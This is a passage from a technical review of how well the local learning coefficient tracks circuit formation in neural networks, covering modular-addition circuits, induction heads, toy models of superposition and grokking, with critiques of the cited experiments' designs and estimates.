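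He and colleagues also give a reason not to date the circuit by the total size of the weights. In their grokking run, the weights were still growing when the test loss first fell sharply, but in Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup.

### Clock or pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm later became known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different algorithm. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the networks instead averaged the two numbers' positions on the circle.

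On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, which is half their sum. The midpoint between 11 and 7, which also add up to 6 on the dial, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called pizza. It fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network needs other frequencies to tell such pairs apart.

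For a frequency with unit angle w, the two algorithms predict different scores for candidate c:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza's extra factor makes the score of the correct answer depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the distance matters a lot. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in a standard one. They also checked whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should in the pizza but not in the clock. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

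McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a band of neighboring answers on its circle. Because each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, the bands from several frequencies have only the correct answer in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

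In networks with one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could usually replace the neurons' activity with simple sine waves without losing accuracy. However, the fact that one abstraction covers both the clock and the pizza does not show that they use their weights in the same way, and McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits can be very different. They also cannot explain why one-layer networks without a trained embedding use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while networks with an embedding or a second hidden layer use only a handful.

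Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same team, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They reanalyzed a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and found the same disc in the first layer of neurons in both. After studying 703 trained models, they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If that is right, the textbook circuit was partly misdescribed.

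Restricted loss probably works under either reading. It keeps only the parts of the output that depend on a + b. In a pizza network, this replaces the extra factor with its average, about 0.64, and the score still peaks at the correct answer. Researchers can therefore test when the LLC changes without settling the dispute. Predicting how much it changes is riskier, because that depends on which weights the circuit constrains.

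### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later contains "Ada" again. A language model can predict "Lovelace" by copying what followed the first time. If we write the pattern as [A][B]…[A], the circuit that does this has two parts in different layers:

1. An attention head in an early layer, the previous-token head, works at the position of [B]. It reads the token just before, a token being a word or part of a word, and stores there that [B] came after [A].
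2. At the second [A], an induction head in a later layer looks for a position marked as coming after [A]. It finds [B] and copies it to the output.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit in small two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Each input had the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for their labels. The correct answer in this example is 0. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could not answer by memorizing them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% at first, because the network was guessing between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose abruptly to over 99.9%.

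Researchers can date the circuit's formation in three ways, the most direct of which is to track attention scores. Singh and colleagues defined the induction strength of each second-layer head as its attention from the final token to the correct label minus its attention from that token to the wrong label. Induction strength rose as accuracy jumped. Previous-token heads can be scored similarly, by the share of their attention that goes from each token to the one before it.

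The in-context learning score is the network's loss late in an ordinary text minus its loss early in the same text, typically at the 500th and 50th tokens. It becomes more negative as the network makes better use of the context. Any mechanism that uses the context can lower the score, so it isn't specific to induction heads.

Ablation tests whether a head matters, but it can mislead when several heads do the same job. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head from their model, accuracy fell by only about 1%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. When they instead kept a single head and removed all the others in its layer, the strongest head reached 98% accuracy, and others also did well. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time might conclude that no induction head had formed.

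Singh and colleagues also studied why the circuit appears so suddenly, using a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they set some of the network's internal activity to what it would be if part of the circuit already worked, and watched how the network learned the rest. This separated three sub-steps:

- storing the previous token
- matching the current token to what was stored
- copying the label to the output

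When Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer's work, the abrupt drop in loss took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The loss curve was also much smoother when they supplied everything except the matching.

Gradual changes in the circuit's three sub-steps can produce an abrupt change in its output. Suppose the output is proportional to the product of the sub-steps' strengths. When each sub-step is at 10% of its final strength, the output is at 0.1% of its final value. At 50% it is 12.5%, and at 90% it is 73%. Most of the improvement in the loss comes late, even if each strength rises steadily.

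Clamping shows that the sub-steps respond to different changes in the training data. Singh and colleagues found that adding more kinds of characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit. Clamping does not date the sub-steps in an ordinary run, where they develop together and affect one another.

The induction circuit's function is well established because interventions confirm each part. It is less certain which heads belong to the circuit and when it was complete. In these networks, three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no fixed pairing between them.

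### Designing a fair test

For all three circuits, the choice of measure can change the estimated formation date, sometimes by thousands of steps. Before running the sampler, the researcher should therefore choose the dating measure, predict the direction and window of the LLC change, and decide how far apart the LLC change and the circuit's formation can be and still count as a match. The window should cover the circuit's gradual growth as well as the final jump in performance.

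Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network could keep improving on unseen pairs while its training loss stayed nearly flat, although they did not test the LLC. They fixed a window of updates 4,500 to 12,000, then ran 20 new networks on addition modulo 31. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% within the window while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Their results for deeper networks and larger primes are weaker evidence because they fixed the criterion in advance but chose the windows afterwards.

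A test also needs several training runs from different random seeds, because checkpoints from one run all contain the same transition and so aren't independent trials. With several runs, the researcher can check whether the LLC changes earlier in the runs where the circuit forms earlier. If one run's LLC curve matches the circuit formation dates from other runs as well as it matches that run's own dates, the match probably comes from something the runs share, such as the training schedule.

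Deliberately changing when a circuit forms is an even better test. More labels delay the induction circuit, and Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delays grokking. If the LLC change tracks the circuit, it should be delayed by a similar amount.

Two of the circuits have an obvious negative control. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization, so a run without any regularization produces a network that only memorizes. The induction circuit needs two layers, so a one-layer transformer can be its control. Weight decay also changes the size of the weights, and removing a layer changes their number, so these controls differ from the main runs in more than the missing circuit. The researcher should therefore add controls from within the main runs, such as heads outside the circuit or long stretches of training in which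 the polygon stays the same.

Finally, the comparison should use changes between checkpoints. Many quantities rise throughout training, and any two that do so will be strongly correlated. In this made-up example, A could be an LLC estimate and B a circuit measure:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Change in A | | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Curve B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
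| Change in B | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The levels of A and B have a correlation of 0.96 only because both curves go up, so it is not strong evidence of a link. The correlation between their changes is exactly zero, and a large step in A is no more likely when B takes a large step.

Using changes in the LLC makes noise a bigger problem, because each change contains the sampling errors of two estimates. If the checkpoints are too close together, these errors can hide a real link. The researcher should space the checkpoints so that the expected change in the LLC is clearly larger than the variation between repeated chains at the same checkpoint.

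## Testing on toy models of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model, and Chen and colleagues were the first to test the LLC on it.

### A formula for the loss

In Chen and colleagues' version, the active input's strength μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average squared error for each pair of input and output is a simple integral. Adding up these integrals gives an exact formula for the loss.

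Suppose the arrows of inputs i and j are less than 90° apart. Write a for the product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, and let output i have a bias b between −a and 0. When input j is active, output i should be zero. It stays at zero until μ exceeds −b/a, and then activity starts to leak in. The average squared error from the leak is

(a + b)³ / 3a

In the pentagon, the arrows have length 1.170 and the biases are −0.282. Neighboring arrows are 72° apart, so a = 1.170² × cos 72° = 0.423, and each leak costs 0.0022. The pentagon's full loss breaks down like this:

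| Source of error | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A represented input, in its own output | 0.0114 |
| A represented input, leaking into its two neighbors | 0.0044 |
| The ignored input | 0.3333 |

In the pentagon, each of the five represented inputs has a loss of 0.0158, and the ignored input has a loss of 0.3333. Averaging over the six gives the loss of 0.0687, four-fifths of which comes from the ignored input. In the hexagon, every input has a loss of 0.0482, three times that of a represented input in the pentagon, but the average is lower because no input is ignored.

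Chen and colleagues found the polygons by setting the derivatives of this formula to zero and solving for the arrows' length and bias. They also looked for larger polygons, but found no solution for any number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four.

### Predicted and estimated coefficients

The network has 18 weights: two for each of the six arrows, plus six biases. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon leaves one direction free and constrains 17, which makes its LLC 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon leaves three more directions free, so its LLC is 14/2 = 7. This counting is valid because the loss has positive curvature in every constrained direction.

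It fails for squares because their arrows are exactly 90° apart. Leaks between neighbors begin at that angle, so the curvature of the loss depends on the direction of approach. For a network with four inputs, Chen and colleagues obtained 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the direction. They have no theoretical values for squares in the six-input network.

They then ran the SGLD estimator at 18 known arrangements. Some contain a dead corner, whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. Others contain a constant guess, an input that has no arrow and whose output is fixed at 1/12. The table shows five of the 18, with the standard deviation across chains in brackets.

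| Arrangement | Loss | Theoretical LLC | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one dead corner and two constant guesses | 0.1528 | unknown | 4.1 (0.7) |
| Square with one constant guess | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

All three estimates that we can check are too high, by between 0.5 and 1.4. The estimated difference between the pentagon and the hexagon is more accurate, at 1.3 against a true 1.5. However, the estimates put the pentagon with a constant guess almost one unit above the hexagon, although the two have the same LLC. A researcher who knew only the estimates might conclude that the pentagon with a constant guess was the more complex solution.

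Part of the excess may come from how Chen and colleagues selected chains. They ran ten chains for each arrangement and discarded any in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. This removes chains that escaped to another polygon, but it also favors chains with a high average loss, which raises the estimate.

The step size is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues chose it by hand for each group of arrangements so that most chains passed the 5% test. It ranged from 0.0000005 for the most degenerate squares to 0.00005 for the pentagons and hexagon. The groups with the smallest steps also had the lowest estimates, and because steps that are too small lower an estimate, the choice of step sizes could have exaggerated the range of estimates. The pentagons and hexagon all used the same step size, so comparing them is safer.

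### The switch in the Bayesian posterior

Chen and colleagues' prediction of a switch near n = 600 comes from setting the free energies of the pentagon and the hexagon equal:

0.06874n + 7 log n + 3.62 = 0.04819n + 8.5 log n + 6.38

The constants 3.62 and 6.38 come from the prior, a standard normal distribution that penalizes long arrows and large biases. Each is half the sum of the squared weights. Collecting terms gives

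0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

At n = 601, both sides equal 12.35, with the right side being 9.60 + 2.75. Without the prior's contribution, the switch would come at about n = 445, so the constant terms matter a lot at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues included only the prior's term and assumed the others were small.

To check the prediction, they drew samples from the posterior with NUTS, a standard sampler that is more exact than SGLD but practical only for small models. For each n they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They classified every sample by how many corners its arrows formed and how many biases were positive. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between n = 600 and n = 700.

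Given these constants, a switch in that range implies an LLC difference between 1.5 and 1.8. A difference of 1 would have put the switch near 430, and a difference of 2 near 780, so the experiment is a fairly sharp test of the theoretical values.

The likelihood that Chen and colleagues give has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but their loss does not. Including the ½ would halve the loss gap and move the predicted switch to about 1,300, so the agreement holds only if the sampler also left out the ½.

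The method also works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below n = 400, many samples resembled no known polygon. At n = 4,000, most chains stayed in the first polygon they reached. Within the workable range, two smaller networks also behaved as predicted. With four inputs, the square dominated at every sample size, and with five, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon. In the five-input network, a square with a constant guess has a lower loss than the plain square but never dominated, as the theory predicted.

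All of this supports the theory behind the LLC, but it doesn't test the SGLD estimator, because the predictions for the pentagon and the hexagon used exact values.

### Plateaus during training

For the training runs, Chen and colleagues started SGD close to a square, with a little random noise, so that the network would pass through several arrangements. They trained on 1,000 data points for 4,500 epochs and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs.

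In one typical run, the loss leveled off at the square with a dead corner and two constant guesses, then dropped to a second plateau at the square with one constant guess and a third at the pentagon. The LLC estimate rose at both drops. Other runs moved between squares as dead corners became active, and some went from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant guess. In every transition that Chen and colleagues list, the loss fell and the estimate rose.

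Seven of 30 random seeds produced a transition. The other 23 would have made good negative controls, because the arrangement of the arrows presumably stayed the same while training continued. Chen and colleagues do not show LLC curves for them, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often the estimate jumps without a transition. They also smoothed each curve over six measurements, so they could date a jump only to within about 150 epochs.

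In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The runs again settled at the losses of known polygons, and plateaus with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

These runs used one step size throughout, since nobody could know in advance which polygons a run would visit. That removes the earlier worry about hand-picked settings, but with this step size the chains at the most degenerate squares moved to arrangements with lower loss, and the estimates came out negative. Estimates at other high-loss plateaus may be too low for the same reason. If so, the error would shrink as the loss falls, and the estimates would rise as a result.

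Each experiment has a flaw that could make the LLC appear to rise, but the flaws are different. The estimates at known polygons came from chains that had passed the escape test, and the training runs had fixed settings. Both experiments put the arrangements in the same general order, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact. The size of a jump during training is much less trustworthy.

### More seeds and denser inputs

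Chen and colleagues' data are as sparse as possible, with only one active input in each example. Neubauer and Assis reproduced these results and then made the data denser, in a project write-up with the same title as the original paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They used 200 seeds for each combination of ten sparsity levels and two kinds of starting weights, a noisy square and a hexagon, for a total of 4,000 runs.

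Neubauer and Assis use inputs that are either 0 or 1, which changes the best solution. With a single active input, a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 makes no errors. The active input's output is 2 − 1 = 1, and its neighbors' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0. But this puts the neighbors exactly where the ReLU switches on, so the loss is not smooth there and Chen and colleagues' method gives no theoretical LLC. Neubauer and Assis could therefore compare their estimates only with other estimates.

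Neubauer and Assis report that solutions with lower loss generally had higher LLC estimates. Among the square-start runs at a sparsity of 0.811, for example, the run with the highest loss had the lowest estimate, and the run with the lowest loss had the highest. Both ended as squares, so the number of corners doesn't fully explain the relationship. The estimate seems to pick up finer differences, such as which biases are positive. They give no correlation coefficient, and they compare different runs rather than testing whether the estimate changes at the moment a run changes shape.

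The starting point often decided the outcome. Runs that began near a square tended to keep that shape, and an input that started with a small arrow and a large negative bias usually stayed dead. Such runs seldom reached the hexagon even where it was the best solution, although a few trials suggested that a larger learning rate would help. One training run is therefore weak evidence of which polygons a network will pass through.

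Neubauer and Assis warn against comparing LLC estimates across levels of sparsity, and one of their results shows why. After 13 updates, the runs that started from the hexagon were probably still close to it, so the weights differed far less between sparsities than the data did. The LLC estimates still differed from one sparsity to another.

### Free energy and transition times

Lakkapragada asked whether the LLC could help predict how long a transition takes. He borrowed an idea from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier molecules must cross. In his version, the time between two stages of training depends exponentially on the change in free energy between them. A plot of the logarithm of the time against that change should then be a straight line.

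He trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints in each. To find transitions, he smoothed the loss curve and looked for segments that contained at least a tenth of the total fall in loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method but downwards with a cruder one that skipped the smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which he suspects were partly a product of the detection method. He calls the experiment inconclusive.

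The result would have been hard to interpret even with a stable slope. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier, but Lakkapragada measured only the free-energy difference between the two sides. The same difference can occur with a fast or a slow transition, depending on the barrier. He leaves estimating the barrier to future work. The two quantities he compared were also not independent, because he defined transitions by drops in the loss, which is part of the free energy.

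The failure is therefore evidence against this particular law of transition times, but it doesn't settle whether the LLC changes when a polygon forms. It also shows that transition times can be unreliable when they are estimated from the loss curve instead of the arrows.

### Networks without a clean transition

None of these experiments had a proper negative control, and a forum user tried to supply one in an informal test in 2026. The user first trained the toy model from 20 seeds at a sparsity of 0.7 and tracked the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how evenly the arrows spread over the plane. In about a quarter of the runs, the effective rank stayed near 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

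That result mildly supports the LLC, but it comes from about five runs and doesn't quite match what the polygon theory predicts. If the network moves to a more complex arrangement and stays there, the estimate should rise and stay high, so estimates in the middle of the jump should be lower than those after it.

Polygons may also have formed in the runs without the jump. Like the ordinary rank, the effective rank is 2 for every regular polygon, so a network could go from a square to a hexagon without a lasting change in effective rank. By one common definition, three arrows of length 1 at 0°, 90° and 180° have an effective rank of 1.8, so the jump to 2.00 could come from a fourth arrow completing the square.

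Training at other sparsities served as a control. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represented two inputs and ignored the rest, so there was no superposition. The LLC estimate still drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7, though it should have stayed fairly stable if it responded only to superposition.

This result shows that a large drift in the LLC is not a reliable sign that superposition has formed. It is weaker evidence that the drift was unrelated to structure, because the network at 0.3 still had to grow two arrows at right angles. It may also have learned constant guesses for the inputs it ignored, which can raise the LLC too. A large rise without superposition is therefore compatible with the theory.

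The comparison also spans different sparsity levels, which Neubauer and Assis advise against. If sparsity is the probability that an input is zero, each input is active 70% of the time at 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. Other things being equal, a small change to the weights affects the loss about 2.3 times as much at 0.3 as at 0.7. An estimate that partly reflects curvature would drift more at 0.3 for that reason alone.

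The timing result is harder to explain away because it comes from within single runs. Individual features appeared at around step 700, but the LLC estimate rose later, along with the jump in effective rank. If the circuit forms when features first appear, the LLC estimate failed to detect it forming. This is less surprising on Chen and colleagues' account, because their LLC values describe completed arrangements of all the arrows, and a network that has only begun to represent its inputs may not be near any of those arrangements.

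## Testing on trained modular addition networks

Networks trained on modular addition have thousands of weights, compared with 18 in the toy model, and researchers largely know the algorithm these networks learn. Studying the networks after training avoids the question of when the circuit formed and leaves only claim (c) to test, that the LLC's value reflects how complex the circuit is.

### Estimates that rise with the prime

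Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) ran this test during a two-day hackathon and reported it in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. Their network looks up an embedding, a short list of coordinates, for each of the two numbers. It multiplies the two embeddings by separate matrices, adds the results, passes the sum through GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) and converts their output into a score for each of the p possible answers. In an example from their code, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, the embedding has 12 dimensions and the hidden layer has 48 units. With p = 53, that makes 4,332 weights, excluding any biases.

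Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks for five primes up to 53 and averaged five runs for each. Their learning-coefficient estimates lay close to a straight line, at about 8p for a prime p. They expected 4p for a network with a single circuit, meaning a single frequency. One way to get 4p is to count two coordinates for each of the p numbers in the embedding and two for each of the p answers at the output. They suggest that the estimates were twice as large because the sampler explores settings in which at least two circuits work. Every network they trained had learned at least four circuits.

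The factor by which the estimates are too high is a little uncertain, because Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as a number of effective dimensions, which is 2λ in the notation of Lau and colleagues. If they plotted the estimator's output, λ, without doubling it, the single-circuit value to compare it with is 2p, and the estimates are four times too high.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of weights also rises linearly with p (60p + 1,152 in the example). Any measure that returned a fixed fraction of the number of weights would also give a nearly straight line. A result from Lakkapragada, who trained networks to compress and restore data of rank r, has the same weakness. His estimates rose with r, and a straight line explained 99.8% of their variation, but he widened the networks' middle layer as r increased, so the number of weights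 rose too.

Two other results show that the estimate depends on more than the number of weights. A network with 4,332 weights and no degeneracy would have an LLC of half that number, 2,166, whereas 8p is only 424. When Panickssery and Vaintrob compared architectures whose weight counts differed by more than a factor of three, the larger networks had only slightly higher estimates.

### Memorizing a random operation

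The most convincing part of the project is its control. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same architecture on a random commutative operation, a table that assigns each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer, the same in either order. Because the table follows no rule, the network can only memorize it.

This is a better control than switching off regularization, the obvious choice for Nanda and colleagues' networks. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry (Vaintrob), Dmitry reports that efficiently designed networks often generalized immediately without weight decay, so removing weight decay would not have guaranteed a network that only memorizes.

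For the random operation, the estimates grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, they nearly equaled the number of training examples (0.8p², or 80% of all pairs) plus a constant. Dmitry's explanation, which he calls a folklore idea, is that memorizing one example takes about one well-chosen weight, so each example adds about one effective dimension. Above p = 25 the quadratic fit got worse, probably because the number of examples to memorize grows as p² while the number of weights grows only as p.

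The near-equality with 0.8p² may be partly luck. At p = 25 the training set has 500 ordered pairs, but because modular addition is commutative, a network that used this symmetry would need to store only about 308 answers. The architecture doesn't force the network to treat a + b and b + a alike, so it may have stored both, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The uncertainty about λ and 2λ also applies here.

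The difference in growth doesn't depend on these constants. At p = 23, the only prime in the range where both experiments are reliable, the fitted rules give LLCs of 184 for the generalizing network and 423 for the memorizing one, leaving out the constant. The two rules give equal values at p = 10, and below that the memorizing network would have the lower LLC, so the claim that memorizing networks have higher LLCs can only hold for problems above a certain size.

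It also assumes that the architecture stays the same. Lakkapragada mentions a test on sine-wave data in which a wide ReLU network served as the memorizer and a linear model with sines and cosines as inputs served as the generalizer. The memorizer had the lower LLC. Wide ReLU networks are so degenerate that this can lower the LLC by more than memorizing raises it, and someone who compared the two numbers without knowing the architectures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model had memorized.

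Panickssery and Vaintrob list several limitations of modular addition as a test. There are only p² possible examples, the answers have no randomness, and the problem is unusually symmetric. It also has many possible answers relative to the number of examples, whereas Watanabe's theory assumes few outputs and unlimited data.

### Four circuits or seven

At p = 53, different runs produced networks with between four and seven circuits, yet their learning-coefficient estimates were all within about 10% of each other. If each circuit added its own constrained weights, the estimate for seven circuits should be nearly twice the estimate for four.

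Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this by redundancy. Suppose a network has two circuits, either of which is enough to do modular addition. Let d₁ and d₂ measure how far the weights have moved from settings at which each circuit works. The loss then behaves like d₁²d₂², which is zero as long as at least one circuit is intact. As with u²v⁴ earlier, the contributions don't add, because the terms are multiplied. If each circuit constrains m weights, the LLC is m/2 for two circuits, and still m/2 for seven. Counting curved directions at the point where both circuits are intact would give zero instead, because d₁²d₂² has no curvature there.

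They also give a formula for networks that need k of their c circuits, and say that the LLC then equals its value for a set of k circuits on its own. That is true for k = 1 but not for larger k. Applying the volume law to their formula gives

λ = cm / 2(c − k + 1)

With k = 2, this is 2m/3 for four circuits and 7m/12 for seven, which is an eighth less. So the estimates should still vary little with the number of circuits, as they did. But a network that needs two of its four circuits has an LLC only a third higher than m/2, so needing two circuits can't be why the estimates were double the single-circuit value.

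Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the independence to hold only in a middle range of settings, especially regularization strength. With strong regularization, the circuits are small, and they expect each one to add to the estimate. With very weak regularization, the circuits are large and the estimate degenerates. They also found that a network with several circuits has a much better loss than the product of its parts would suggest, which the redundancy picture doesn't capture.

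Vaintrob later proposed a different picture in *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, treating the learning coefficient as a circuit's complexity divided by the reduction in (logarithmic) error it produces. Memorizing one example takes about one unit of complexity and improves the result on one of p² examples, so the ratio is about p². An addition circuit takes about p units and improves the result on every example, so the ratio is about p. Seven such circuits have seven times the complexity and reduce the logarithmic error seven times as much, so the ratio stays the same. This reproduces both growth rates and the independence from the number of circuits, but Vaintrob calls it a cartoon and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't establish whether 8p is the right value.

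### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues derived exact formulas for a simpler network with no embedding. The input is a list of 2p entries, all zero except for a 1 marking the first number to be added and a 1 marking the second. Each of K hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs, squares it and adds a multiple of the result to each of the p outputs.

The formula for a solution that has learned features comes from counting directions:

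1. A neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, 3p in total.
2. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, because of the squaring. That frees one direction and leaves 3p − 1.
3. If the neurons are in general position, meaning that no special relation holds among their weights, their directions don't overlap. The network then has K(3p − 1) constrained directions.
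4. Each direction adds 1/2, so λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change during training. The network is then a linear model with K fixed features and p outputs. If r of the features are independent, the LLC is pr/2. They bound r between 2p − 1 and K, which puts the LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

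With p = 53 and K = 1,024, a size used in the experiments, the first formula gives 80,896, just below half the number of weights (81,408). The memorizing range is about 2,783 to 27,136, and the upper end is the relevant one. The squared sums can produce any function of the 2,809 possible pairs, so 1,024 random features are almost certain to be independent.

The generalizing solution is therefore about three times as complex as the memorizing one, and the ratio is nearly the same for every p and K. Yet Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC.

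### Which solution is more complex?

They answer that K(3p − 1)/2 is a reference value for generic solutions. If a trained network uses only K_eff distinct neurons, K_eff replaces K, and special relations among the neurons can lower the value further. At p = 53, the generalizing solution's value is below 27,136 when K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the neurons.

Trained networks are probably far from generic. He and colleagues found that in similar two-layer networks, each neuron ends up with a single frequency and its phases line up. Neurons that share a frequency have input weights made from the same four waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers, and output weights made from the same two waves, so their directions overlap heavily. Counting as before gives at most 26p − 32 directions per frequency, or 1,346 for p = 53, however many neurons share it.

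The two formulas are also not directly comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the input weights fixed, while the generalizing formula lets every weight vary, as the sampler does. If every weight can vary, the memorizing network, rather than the generalizing one, should be in general position when its input weights are nearly random.

But even then 80,896 is too high. The derivation assumes that any two sets of quadratic functions can be told apart using the data. That fails here because each number is encoded by a single 1, so no input contains two values for the first number at once. With p outputs for each of p² pairs, at most 148,877 directions can matter, fewer than the 161,792 in the formula. The sampler uses only the training set, which holds 40% of the pairs, so the limit is lower still, at about 59,500.

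| Count for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Half the directions |
|---|---|
| Every weight | 81,408 |
| Generic solution, by the formula | 80,896 |
| Generic solution, at most, on all pairs | 74,438 |
| Generic solution, at most, on the training pairs | about 29,800 |
| Memorizing solution with frozen input weights | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| One frequency per neuron, all 26 frequencies in use, at most | 17,498 |
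| One frequency per neuron, five frequencies in use, at most | 3,365 |

When the two solutions are compared on equal terms, the order that Cullen and colleagues describe looks plausible again, with perhaps 29,800 for memorizing and 17,498 or less for generalizing. However, the last two rows don't give a firm upper limit, because they count only directions with curvature, and a direction without curvature can still raise the loss at higher order and add to the LLC. The formulas alone don't establish the order, so relying on it requires looking at the trained neurons.

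### Growth with width

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with a range of primes p and widths K and found that the final estimate rose linearly with both. They take this as support for the formula K(3p − 1)/2. The support is weak, because the formula is almost exactly half the weight count, and any fixed fraction of the weight count would also rise linearly with p and K. The slopes could have shown whether one half is the right fraction, but Cullen and colleagues do not interpret absolute values, because these depend so strongly on the sampler's settings.

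Their baseline settings may explain this. On a quadratic loss, a constrained direction should add 0.5 to the estimate, whatever its curvature. With nβ = 30, γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001 and 600 draws after 100 steps of burn-in, it adds about 0.49 if its curvature is 10, about 0.30 if it is 1, and only 0.05 if it is 0.1. Many curvatures in this network are probably small, because an input weight affects only the 1 in 53 examples that contain its number.

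The growth with width is harder to reconcile with the 2023 result. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks had only slightly higher estimates, and took this as evidence that the estimator was working, since redundant weights shouldn't change the true LLC. Cullen and colleagues found that estimates grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalized, and concluded that a wide network is not a small one with redundant neurons added.

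Both could be right about their own networks. The 2023 networks had a trained embedding and learned only four to seven frequencies at p = 53. Cullen and colleagues' networks have no embedding. If they resemble the one-layer networks that McCracken and colleagues studied, they use about 26 frequencies, so the extra neurons in a wider network have more frequencies to represent.

This can explain growth only until every frequency has about ten neurons, which takes about 260 neurons at p = 53. After that, further neurons with a single frequency add no new curved directions. If the estimate keeps rising in proportion to K well beyond that point, either the neurons don't closely match the textbook circuit or the sampler is responding to something other than the number of constrained directions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by listing the neurons' frequencies and phases at each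 width, merging the duplicates and running the sampler again. Merging leaves the network's function unchanged, so if the estimate then fell sharply, redundant neurons would have been raising it.

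## Following the coefficient through grokking

Testing claim (a), that the LLC changes when a circuit forms, requires estimating the LLC during training. Grokking suits this test because training loss and training accuracy show little sign of changes inside the network for most of the time between memorization and generalization.

### The rise and fall of the estimate

Cullen and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained quadratic networks with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons from 100 random seeds, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They ran the sampler only on training data and at their baseline settings throughout, with three chains per estimate.

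Training accuracy reaches its maximum almost at once. The average estimate then climbs to a peak while accuracy on unseen pairs is still low, and falls as that accuracy rises sharply. It keeps falling for some time after both accuracies level off. The curve closely resembles the loss on unseen pairs, even though the sampler never used those pairs.

This resemblance is an empirical finding, not a prediction of singular learning theory, and it may not hold in other networks. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n, but that result concerns solutions that are optimal for the whole data distribution. A network that has only memorized its training pairs is far from optimal on the rest.

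Averaging over 100 seeds also hides the timing within each run. If the estimate dropped in a single step at a different epoch in each run, the average would still decline gradually. Part of the decline may also come from lower curvature, because the Hessian trace peaks and falls with the estimate until the accuracies level off.

### Learning rate and weight decay

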